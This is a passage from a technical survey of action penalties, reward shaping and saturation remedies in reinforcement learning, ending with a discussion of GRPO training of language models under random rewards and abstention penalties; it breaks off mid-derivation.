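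Klassen uses a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 to show what goes wrong without a potential. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. With a potential, the bicycle would have lost as much reward riding away as it gained riding towards the goal.

An action penalty does not cancel in this way, because its total over an attempt depends on how hard the motor pushes the car. No choice of Φ can reproduce it. Suppose the car is about to hit the left wall whether the motor is on or off. The collision sets its velocity to zero, so it ends up in the same state either way. A potential-based term would be the same in both cases, but the penalty is 0.1 with the motor at full force and zero with it off. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any shaping that is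 not potential-based can change the optimal policy.

Replacing the penalty with potential-based shaping would not solve the problem. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), as a baseline would, so it preserves the best policy but does not favour small actions. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that it leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged and can make the updates noisier. For methods that learn a value for each action, Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it has the same effect as starting with different value estimates. This equivalence may fail for neural networks, so a potential can still change how a neural critic learns, but it does not consistently favour small actions.

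### Potentials that depend on the action

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method in 2003 to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, describe two versions. The look-ahead version adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a),$$

where a′ is the next action. An action penalty fits this form if Φ(s,a) = (λ/2)a². The agent then pays for its current action and gets back the discounted charge for its next one. After cancellation, the value it learns for an action is the true value minus (λ/2)a².

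Choosing the action with the highest learned value would therefore still favour small actions. To recover the best policy, the agent has to cancel the penalty by adding Φ(s,a) back before it chooses. This works if the best policy always picks the same action in a given state. If the best policy is random, as it can be when the agent cannot tell two states apart, recovering it is difficult.

For policy-gradient methods, Xiao and colleagues add the potential back in the actor's update. A full correction cancels the shaping in REINFORCE, but in an actor-critic method the shaping still has some influence until the critic's estimates settle. The look-back version uses the previous action instead of the next one, with F = Φ(s,a) − Φ(s₋₁,a₋₁)/γ, where the subscript −1 marks the previous step. This version needs no correction because, from the current step onwards, the shaping terms add up to a quantity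 that the current action cannot affect.

Xiao and colleagues ran each of these methods 10 times on the continuous valley task. They describe the motor penalty as a², ten times the documented amount, which makes standing still even more attractive. Every run ended either at the goal or stationary at the bottom.

| Shaping | Runs that learned to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Potential based on position | 20% |
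| Look-ahead, based on state and action | 40% |
| Look-back, based on state and action | 100% |

The potential based on position rises towards the goal, so it discourages the car from first backing up the other hill. The two potentials based on the action favour pushing in the direction the car is already moving, which is how it builds momentum. These results show that good advice can overcome the trap while the penalty stays in place. But this advice nearly solves the task, so a designer who can write it down may not need much reinforcement learning.

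### Fading the penalty out

A penalty can instead be faded out during training. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists fading among the methods that keep the optimal policy intact, since the final objective contains no shaping. The agent may still fail to find that policy. A car that has learned to stand still, with hardly any randomness left in its actions, receives zero reward before and after the penalty fades, so it gets no signal to start moving.

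Fading the penalty too early brings back the extreme actions. The action settles at s/λ, so with a spurious slope s of 0.01, lowering the penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 0.001 moves the action from 0.1 to 10, far outside a typical range. The designer should therefore lower λ when there is evidence that the reward has become informative, such as regular successes, rather than after a fixed number of steps.

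Li and Shi fade their penalties and credits once the model reliably follows the rules. On one set of file-handling tasks, leaving them at full strength led to needlessly long attempts and a lower final success rate. In theorem proving, where the credit rewarded real progress towards a proof, fading made no clear difference. So fading matters most when the added term conflicts with the task, as an action penalty does when the best action is at the limit of the allowed range.

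### Adding the penalty after the task is learned

Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, reversed the order by training agents on the task reward alone and then adding a penalty of w times the sum of the absolute values of the actions. The system stored both rewards for every step, so it could reuse its early data after the switch. It switched when the critic's estimate of the value of the actor's actions had stayed above a threshold for a while, which they took as a sign that the actor had learned the task.

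They compared this two-stage method with training on the full reward from the start, using 15 simulated control tasks, two algorithms (TD3 and SAC), two values of w and four seeds. The two-stage method did as well or better in almost every case. The gain was largest where the penalty hindered learning. On tasks such as spinning an object with a finger or running with a simulated cheetah, some agents trained on the full reward never learned the task and earned most of their score by keeping their actions small. The two methods differed little on balancing a pole, because that task already calls for small actions.

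The penalties were large compared with the task reward, which was at most 1 point per step. At w = 1, full force on the cheetah's six motors subtracted 6 points per step. A penalty on absolute values also suppresses small actions more than a squared penalty does. If an action adds s points of reward per unit of force and s is less than w, the best action is exactly zero, whereas with a squared penalty it would be s/λ.

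On some tasks neither method learned anything, and delaying the penalty did not help. The automatic switch also relies on the critic, so a critic that overestimates the value of the current actions could trigger the penalty before the agent has learned the task.

Freitag and colleagues also trained a mobile robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They scaled its penalties for speed, acceleration and straying from the path so that good behaviour earned a positive reward. If every step had earned a negative reward, the robot could have learned to crash immediately to end the attempt. The two-stage method again did better, and with SAC the robot kept a high success rate at every penalty weight.

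### Penalties in stages

In *Learning Robust Policies for Generalized Debris Capture with an Automated Tether-Net System*, Zeng, Hecht and colleagues (2022) used penalties against two opposite failures. A simulated spacecraft launched a net at a piece of debris, and the policy decided when to close the net. From the start of training, the policy received a penalty for closing it too early that grew as the square of how early it was. Since most other steps earned positive rewards, the policy could then score well by never closing the net.

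Zeng and colleagues added a 50-point penalty for never closing the net, but only after 300,000 training steps. They also raised the weight on the quality of the final capture twentyfold between the second stage and the last. The schedule follows the order of the policy's likely mistakes, because the policy first learns not to close the net too soon and then has to learn not to wait forever.

The best policy made a secure capture in 94% of 100 simulated attempts from varied starting conditions. Zeng and colleagues had also optimised a fixed closing time for a single starting condition, and it achieved 96% from that condition. The best policy came from step 120,000, before the penalty for never closing took effect, so its success cannot be used to judge that penalty. Training had not converged after 1.5 million steps, and they did not compare the schedule against a constant reward.

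### Letting the penalty adjust itself

A designer can also set a limit on the actions and let training find λ. If c is the largest acceptable average of a², the rule is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\overline{a^2}-c)\big),$$

where η is a small step size and the bar denotes an average over recent actions. The penalty grows while the actions are too large and shrinks when they are small. SAC commonly adjusts the weight of its entropy bonus in a similar way, to keep the policy's randomness near a target. The penalty that Williams and colleagues used on their shuttle policy followed a cruder version, doubling or halving its weight.

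With c = 0.25 and a spurious slope of 0.01, λ settles at 0.02, which holds the action at 0.5. In the valley, such a penalty would fade once the average force fell below 0.5, so it would not push the car to a standstill, though the task's own motor penalty still would. If the best policy stays within the limit, λ goes to zero and the bias disappears. Otherwise the bias remains, although a limit on the average still allows full force on a quarter of the steps. The rule can also oscillate if λ changes much faster than the policy.

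Gupta and colleagues use a second optimisation process to choose the weight of an added reward. This process selects the weight that gives the best final policy, as measured by the original task reward, and can reduce it to zero if the added reward does harm. This avoids the need to choose a limit, but it requires an informative task reward, because if every policy the agent tries scores zero, every weight looks equally good.

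### Early protection and late economy

These schedules seem to conflict on when to apply the penalty. A penalty against runaway actions has to start early, because the actor can reach an action limit before it finds any reward. In experiments by Matheron and colleagues, runs that found the reward late were less likely to learn the task. If the penalty is meant to save effort, it is safest to add it late, once the agent has learned how effort leads to reward.

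The conflict is sharpest when a single term has to both prevent extreme actions and reduce effort. A designer can instead use a soft bound in the actor's loss from the first update, which doesn't penalize moderate actions, and add an effort penalty to the reward later. Freitag and colleagues tested only the late effort penalty. Bjorck and colleagues, whose small penalty freed saturated walking agents, tested only an early one. Neither group tested the combination, but it is a reasonable inference from their results.

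The first success is probably too early to add the action penalty. The reward from reaching the goal once in thousands of steps may not yet outweigh the penalty avoided by standing still, so it makes sense to wait until the policy reaches the goal regularly.

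## What else keeps actions away from the extremes?

An action penalty pulls the action towards zero, whatever pushed it outwards. Most alternatives address a single cause, such as a squashing function that blocks the gradient or a critic that overestimates untried actions. Many of them leave the task's objective unchanged, but each can fail when something else pushes the action outwards.

### Limits on the output

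Clipping and tanh squashing keep the executed action within the allowed range, but neither stops the policy's raw output from growing. Hausknecht and Stone compared squashing with two methods that change the critic's gradient before it reaches the actor.

The simpler method sets the slope to zero when a number has reached its limit and the slope would push it further out. The numbers still left their ranges, with agents trying, for example, to dash with a power of 120 when the maximum was 100. Hausknecht and Stone suspect that updates meant for other numbers pushed them out, since all the outputs share weights. One of the two agents also developed extremely high value estimates, and neither learned to reach the ball reliably.

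The other method, inverting gradients, multiplies the slope g for a number p by a factor that depends on its position in the range:

$$g' = g\cdot\begin{cases}\dfrac{p_{\max}-p}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}} & \text{if } g>0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{p-p_{\min}}{p_{\max}-p_{\min}} & \text{if } g<0.\end{cases}$$

As the action p nears its upper limit, the factor shrinks an outward slope towards zero. Beyond the limit the factor is negative, so the same slope pushes p back. An inward slope keeps its full strength at the limit, so the actor can move away from the limit as soon as the critic's slope turns inward. With a range of −1 to 1, a critic slope of −1 and a step size of 0.01, the action goes from 1 to 0 in 139 updates. With the same slope and step size, a tanh actor that starts at a pre-activation of 5 takes about 276,000 updates to reach 0.

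Both agents trained with inverted gradients learned to approach the ball and score, and their dash power reached 98.8. Hausknecht and Stone then trained five more, which also learned to score. Three of the seven were more reliable than the hand-written program that won the 2012 RoboCup, a robot football competition.

With inverting gradients, the action still approaches its limit if the critic's error always points outwards, although it can leave quickly once the error fades. The method helps more against noise. When the slope is equally likely to point either way, inward steps near a limit are larger than outward ones, so the action drifts back to the middle. This also biases a policy whose best action is at the limit. If the slope always has the same size but points outwards in nine updates out of ten and inwards in the tenth, the action settles around 0.8, although the average slope favours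 1.

*Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (2016) avoids this bias by changing the gradient only when an action violates a bound, but then nothing pulls the policy back while it drifts within the bounds.

### Normalising the actor's output

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL*, limit the pre-activations directly. If the action has K components with pre-activations μ₁ to μ_K, their average size is

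$$G=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|\mu_k|.$$

When G is greater than 1, the actor divides every component by G. It then adds exploration noise and applies the tanh.

The rule came out of an attempt to explain why soft actor-critic (SAC) performs so well. Wang and colleagues trained SAC with and without its entropy term on two simulated robots, using 10 seeds. On Walker, which has six action components, removing the term made little difference, and the pre-activations mostly stayed between −1 and 1 either way. On Humanoid, which has 17, removing it made performance much worse. In the component they plotted, most pre-activations were between −1.5 and 1.5 with the entropy term and far beyond ±10 without it. Without the term, the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.3, which was too little to move a saturated action away from its limit, so exploration almost stopped.

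They concluded that the entropy term's main benefit on this family of tasks is to prevent saturation. To test this, they built an algorithm with the normalisation rule but no entropy term. It performed as well as SAC or better on five of the hardest tasks in the family. A version with inverted gradients reached a similar final level, though on Humanoid it learned slowly at first and varied a lot between seeds. When they removed the normalisation, scores varied widely and sometimes fell sharply.

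This is strong evidence for these tasks, which give the agent some reward throughout training. The entropy term may matter more for exploration when rewards are rare.

The rule can also prevent an agent from using full force. Bjorck and colleagues note that an action with one component can never exceed tanh(1), or about 0.76, apart from noise. With 17 components, one can still get close to its limit if the others are small. In their experiments, output normalisation worked well on the walking task, with an average score of 952.1, but on acrobot, where a single motor must swing up a two-link pendulum, it scored 13.3 against 122.0 for the unmodified agent. They suspect that the restricted range caused this failure. A vanishing gradient may have contributed, because with one component the rule turns every raw output above 1 into exactly 1, so further changes have no effect. Normalising the layer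 before the output, which worked better in their tests, does not impose this cap.

### An entropy bonus on squashed actions

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) gives a formula for the probability density of an action after the tanh. For one component with pre-activation u, it implies that the entropy of the action is

$$H(a)=H(u)+\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1-\tanh^2 u)\big],$$

where the last term is the average logarithm of the tanh's derivative. This logarithm is 0 at u = 0, −4.6 at 3, −8.6 at 5 and −18.6 at 10. Far from zero, the tanh compresses a wide spread of pre-activations into nearly identical actions, so a policy there has little entropy even if its bell curve is wide. Moving into the flat part of the tanh therefore costs entropy, at a rate of about 2 for each further unit of u.

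With a bonus of weight β, this cost pulls u inwards with strength 2β·tanh(u), which stays close to 2β however deep the saturation. The critic's slope s, by contrast, shrinks as it passes back through the tanh. For a narrow policy, the two balance when

$$s\,(1-a^2)=2\beta a.$$

If s equals β, the action settles at 0.41. Even if s is 100 times β, the action settles at 0.99, where the pre-activation is only about 2.65. The bonus therefore always stops the pre-activation from growing eventually, as a penalty on the pre-activation does.

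*On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (Nauman and Cygan, 2023) shows the effect of SAC's entropy term on a task in which a simulated humanoid has to stand. SAC's actions jumped between their limits without the term, but adding it kept the policy's centre in the range where the tanh is not saturated.

Their own method adds a second actor that only explores. This actor has no entropy bonus, but a penalty keeps its policy close to that of the first actor, which has one. Across 15 tasks, removing the penalty cut the score to 42% of the full method's when the agent trained with few updates per step, and to 77% with many updates. The penalty also keeps the exploration data relevant to the first actor, so saturation may explain only part of the drop.

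An entropy bonus may make the policy more random than the task requires, and how well it keeps actions away from the extremes depends on β. SAC usually lowers β once the policy is random enough. It measures randomness by the total entropy of all the action components, so one component can saturate while the others remain random. Even with this bonus, the SAC policy examined in *Beyond Distributions* was often saturated.

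### Penalties on change between actions

A smoothness penalty depends on the difference between successive actions instead of their size. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* uses one in a simulated aircraft that must follow a changing angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. One actor chooses how fast the nose should pitch up or down, and a second moves the control surface to achieve that rate. The penalty grows with the fourth power of the predicted change in each command. Training adjusts the penalty's weight automatically, with a target of at most 0.01 degrees of change per step for the control surface.

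The table shows the effect on the input and derivative of each actor's tanh.

| Actor | Input without penalty | Derivative without penalty | Input with penalty | Derivative with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch rate | 7.5 to 10 | at most 0.001 | −0.6 to 0.6 | at least 0.6 |
| Control surface | 5 to 7.5 | at most 0.001 | −0.4 to 0.4 | at least 0.85 |

Without the penalty, a tracking error of about 0.1 degrees was enough to trigger a full pitch-rate command. As the error changed sign, the commands jumped from one limit to the other.

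The training cost already included a small penalty on the size of each command, but it did not keep commands away from the extremes. For the first actor, the penalty for a full command of 20 degrees per second was 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 20² = 0.002, no more than the penalty for a tracking error of 0.045 degrees. A larger action penalty might also have worked, but the study did not compare it with the fix it used.

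A smoothness penalty that is too strong makes the controls sluggish. In tests with altered aerodynamics, the controller with the strictest limit on its control surface had an average tracking error of 0.277 degrees, compared with 0.047 degrees for the most accurate one. The two controllers' settings for how quickly the penalty weights grew differed by less than 0.5%, so the right strictness may be hard to choose in advance. A low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes from a signal, also smoothed the commands when the designers included it during training, but it adds a delay.

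A smoothness penalty does not discourage an actor from giving the same extreme action in every state, because the change between its actions is zero. In the flight task, the tracking error ruled out a constant command and the penalty ruled out rapid switching, which left moderate commands. If the reward were uninformative, nothing would rule out the constant command, and the actor could drift to a limit and incur no penalty once it was there.

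### Restraining the critic

An actor often moves outwards because the critic overestimates actions that are rare or missing in its training data. Layer normalisation limits these estimates by rescaling a hidden layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. If h is the normalised layer after its activation function and w contains the weights of the last layer, then

$$|q(s,a)|=|w^\top h|\le \|w\|\,\|h\|.$$

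The normalisation limits the size of h for every input, so the critic's estimate cannot grow without limit, even at an untried action. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, used this in a version of SAC that drew half of each training batch from earlier recordings. It stopped the critic's values from diverging on complex tasks, as they had done without it. The actor remained free to try actions outside the recordings, whereas a penalty for leaving the data would have discouraged them.

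Layer normalisation can bound the critic's estimates, but the actor follows their slope, and a bounded estimate can still rise all the way to the action limit. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured action sizes on four fixed datasets. The recorded actions averaged between 0.62 and 0.84 of the maximum size. The actions that the critic rated highest averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 without layer normalisation, and between 0.94 and 0.99 with it.

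PARS, the paper's remedy, multiplies the rewards by a large constant, which makes a normalised critic distinguish more sharply between familiar and unfamiliar actions. Without normalisation, larger rewards can destabilise training, as they did for the simulated car that Ye and colleagues trained. PARS also trains the critic to give the lowest possible value to impossible actions, typically 100 to 1,000 times beyond the allowed range. This tends to make its estimates fall as actions move outwards, with little effect on values inside the range. PARS matched or beat earlier methods across a range of tasks.

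These remedies address extrapolation, which is only one source of a false slope. In the rewardless experiment by Matheron and colleagues, the critic's training data covered the allowed actions, but the actor still drifted. Bounding the critic does not make it flat, and with Adam even a negligible slope can move the actor almost as fast as a large one would.

The effect of normalisation also depends on where it is applied. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) added layer normalisation to a critic that already had a slowly updated copy for computing targets and a second critic to counter overestimation, and scores still rose substantially. In *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), normalising only the actor made training on a simulated cheetah less stable, while normalising both the actor and the critic worked best. Bjorck and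 colleagues also normalised both, and their average score rose from 404.8 to 507.1, but their score on acrobot fell from 122.0 to 43.5.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each value using statistics from a batch of samples, carries another risk. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) reports poor results when the critic evaluates the actor's new actions using statistics from stored actions. The paper's explanation is that using those statistics hides how far the actor has moved from the data.

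Many agents train two critics and use the lower estimate, which can also prevent them from learning about a rare reward. If one critic outputs zero everywhere, the training target for both is close to zero, and the other learns to output zero as well. Bjorck and colleagues instead averaged the two estimates when training the critics, but still used the lower one to train the actor. On four tasks with sparse rewards, the mean score rose from 689.7 to 787.8.

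### Waiting for the first reward

The most direct way to prevent drift before any reward arrives is to delay updating the networks until one does. Until then, the actor keeps its initial weights, which usually give moderate actions, and the agent collects data using its exploration noise.

Bjorck and colleagues found no significant gain from the delay alone on these four tasks, where an agent might go 100 episodes without a reward. They also combined the delay with the averaged critics and with longer self-supervised training, in which the image network learns from the camera images without rewards. The table gives the average score over the four tasks, with 10 seeds per task.

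| Other changes to the agent | Without delay | With delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 690 | 705 |
| Longer self-supervised training | 595 | 737 |
| Averaged critics | 788 | 704 |
| Both | 837 | 788 |

The delay raised the average in two comparisons and lowered it in two, so it has no consistent benefit here. All of these agents had the action penalty and normalised features, so a fairer test would use an agent with neither.

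If training waits for a reward that the initial policy never finds, it never starts. A single success may also be too little for the critic to learn from, so the actor can still drift after updates begin. In the valley task, the motor penalty gives a nonzero reward almost immediately, so the rule would have to wait for the goal reward specifically.

### Leaving a saturated softmax policy

A policy that chooses among fixed options needs a different remedy, because it has no tanh. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, change the update to the logits. After the agent draws option A and receives reward R, the usual update to the logit of option i and their alternative are

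$$\Delta\theta_i=\alpha(R-b)\big(\mathbf{1}[A=i]-\pi(i)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta\theta_i=\alpha(R-b)\,\mathbf{1}[A=i].$$

Here b is the baseline, π(i) is the probability of option i, and **1**[A = i] is 1 for the option drawn and 0 for the others. If b equals the policy's average reward, the two updates have the same average. But when the policy chooses one option 99.9% of the time, the usual update changes that option's logit by only a thousandth of α(R − b), while the alternative changes it by the full amount.

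Suppose three options pay 0, 0 and 1 on average, and the policy almost always chooses the first. With a correct baseline, noise in the reward makes the first logit take a random walk, which may eventually bring it back down. If the first option has a probability of 99.9%, its logit is 7.6 above the others. With a step size of 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the walk typically takes about 5,800 draws to cover that distance, and it may raise the logit instead of lowering it.

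A baseline that starts too high works much faster. If b starts at 2 and moves 1% of the way towards each new reward, every draw of the first option initially lowers its logit by about 0.2, and the gap closes in about 50 draws. Garg and colleagues prove that if b stays above every option's average reward r(i), small average updates lead to a policy with

$$\pi(i)\propto\frac{1}{b-r(i)}.$$

With b fixed at 2, the three options would have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. This policy tries the best option often enough to discover its value, although it is not the best policy. As the baseline becomes accurate, the bias disappears. A baseline below every reward instead pushes the policy further towards certainty.

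The alternative matched or beat the usual update in experiments on simple choice problems and larger reinforcement learning tasks. Some experiments started with saturated policies, and others changed the task after the policy had settled, which is similar to a reward becoming informative late.

The method is better at freeing a stuck policy than at preventing drift. If all options have the same average reward but the rewards are noisy, the policy's random walk no longer slows near certainty, so the policy can reach an extreme sooner as well as leave it. Large batches average out the noise, which makes it harder for the policy to escape, but they do not affect the pull from a high baseline. The derivation is specific to a softmax over fixed options, so it does not apply when the action is a continuous force.

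### Common practice and remaining gaps

Tanh squashing is a standard choice for continuous actions. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as the common way to keep samples from a bell curve within bounds, and He and colleagues used it in their 2026 experiments with walking and standing. Layer normalisation in the critic is an established addition to methods that use recorded data. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) combines it with an entropy term. These individual examples do not show how widespread the combination is.

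| Cause | Remedy | Side effect or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action leaves its range | Clipping or tanh | Gradient can vanish at the limit |
| Tanh blocks the way back | Inverting gradients | Noise biases the action towards the middle |
| Pre-activations grow too large | Output normalisation | Full force may be unavailable |
| Saturation removes exploration | Entropy bonus after squashing | Extra randomness; depends on the bonus weight |
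| Actions jump between limits | Smoothness penalty | Sluggish control; allows a constant extreme |
| Critic's values grow without limit | Layer normalisation | Values can still rise towards the action limit |
| Critic favours untried extremes | Low values for impossible actions | Does not remove errors within the data |
| Drift before any reward | Delayed training | May never start; no consistent gain in tests |
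| Softmax policy is stuck | Alternative gradient estimator | A low baseline makes saturation worse |

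## Does the same failure occur when language models are trained?

The same failure can partly occur in language models. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word). It turns logits into probabilities like any other policy over fixed options, so it can also drift towards certainty and stay there. But a language model has already learned to write before reinforcement learning starts, so drift leads to different behaviour than it does in an untrained actor.

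### How GRPO compares answers

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for training language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. It needs no critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, the program gives each one a reward r_i, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

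where r̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

With n₊ right answers and n₋ wrong ones, each right answer gets an advantage of √(n₋/n₊) and each wrong one −√(n₊/n₋). A single right answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each right answer in an evenly split group. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a lucky guess gets this large advantage too. On a question with four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and the update does not distinguish its correct guesses from sound reasoning.

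GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers as its baseline. If all the answers in the group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward does not change the model. GRPO therefore avoids the drift that a constant reward causes in a policy gradient without a baseline.

Random rewards, by contrast, produce full-sized updates that point in random directions, which leads to the random walk derived earlier. If a coin toss decides each reward, every answer is as likely to score above the group average as below it, so its expected advantage is zero. But in any particular group, some answers are rewarded and others aren't. With 16 answers, the average size of an advantage is 0.97, about the same as with real rewards in an evenly split group.

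Making the random rewards rarer does not make the individual updates smaller. If each answer earns a reward with probability 0.001, about 98% of groups are tied. In almost all the others, a single answer gets the reward, and its advantage is 3.87.

### Models that improved on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with rewards assigned by coin toss. After 300 steps, its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution added 24.1.

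Rewarding responses at random with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, instead of 0.5, also led to gains of 15 to 20 points, after a period in which accuracy fluctuated. With a probability of zero, all responses in each group received the same reward, so the model did not change.

Much of the improvement came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues got a similar effect without any training. Making the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points.

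The same opening sentence lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Random rewards also did little to help Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, and some got worse. Even the Qwen model gained little from the rewards that did not depend on correct answers when it was tested on AIME 2025, a competition held after its training data ended. Its score changed by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

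So an uninformative reward can change a language model a lot. In these runs, however, training reinforced a behavior the model already had, and the score rose because that behavior happened to be good.

### Clipping or memorised questions?

Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping could explain why training favours the model's existing tendencies even if the average push is zero. GRPO often makes several updates from the same batch of answers, and clipping limits how far they can move the policy. For each token, the algorithm divides the new probability by the old one. It typically ignores a positive advantage once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a negative advantage once it falls below 0.8.

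With random rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel on average while the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, only negative advantages still affect the update, pushing the probability down, and below 0.8 only positive ones do, pushing it up. This treats likely tokens differently, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. A token with an old probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. A token that starts at 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6.

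When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a robust gain over about 650 steps, though results varied widely between seeds and some runs improved by chance. They originally left the exact mechanism open. In their February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping and warn that such gains do not reflect a real improvement in capability.

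Wu and colleagues instead blame leaked test questions. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could complete a single problem. The two explanations are compatible, because if the model has memorised the answers, their tokens already have high probabilities, which clipping would raise further.

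To test a case without leaks, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

They also found that part of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 was due to the prompt format. The untrained model scored much lower with the standard chat format than with plain text, and training largely brought it up to the score it could already reach with plain text.

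### Two tests of these explanations

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-reward training several times with and without clipping. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with it sometimes got worse, so clipping is not necessary for the gain.

They also calculate that the ordinary training signal in one update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary signal averages to zero under random rewards. A correction one-seventeenth as large that always pointed in the same direction would exceed the ordinary signal's cumulative effect after about 300 updates, which is how long Shao and colleagues trained their models.

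Clipping did change which way the policy drifted. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Scores improved in some runs with clipping and some without, so the improvement did not come from the policy becoming more certain.

Random rewards also helped R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, the model improved and did not collapse.

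Chen and colleagues conclude that leaked questions do not explain the gains. The Llama result only weakly supports this because, as they note, both the model's base version and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

Their own explanation is that stronger models suffer less when rewards are wrong. If n of the G answers are right, random rewards reduce the total reward of the right answers, measured relative to the group average, by an expected

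$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}.$$

But this is exactly what those answers would have received with correct rewards, so the average difference is zero, however strong the model is. The variance of the loss is a quarter of the same expression and shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. The smaller variance can explain why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of its answers. The study used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, after another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. Each version wrote answers to computer-generated arithmetic problems. Both versions then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, and each combination of model and answers was run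 16 times.

| Answers written by | Version trained | Initial accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the quality of the answers cannot fully explain the result. Leaked questions cannot fully explain it either, because the problems were new.

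The results varied widely between runs and between versions of the model. When the later version wrote fresh answers as it learned, it gained 26.8 points on average over eight runs. Four of those runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four ended, on average, close to where they had started. Mao and colleagues tested 12 versions from this stage of OLMo-2's training. The average gain ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three versions. This pattern fits a random walk that only sometimes reaches a useful habit.

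The prompt also affects where the walk can lead. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the cause of these gains as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Whatever the cause, a rising score does not prove that the reward is informative.

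### A model that abstains from every question

Training a model to admit ignorance can produce a much clearer extreme. To discourage made-up answers, developers can give 1 point for a right answer, subtract λ points for a wrong one and give 0 for abstaining. If an answer is right with probability q, answering earns

$$m = q-\lambda(1-q)$$

on average. A rational agent would answer whenever m is positive, which means whenever q is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4.5, that threshold is 82%.

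Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that gradient training can instead teach a model to abstain from everything. Suppose the model answers with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the gap between its logits for answering and abstaining. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its original version. The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The slope of the combined objective with respect to v is then

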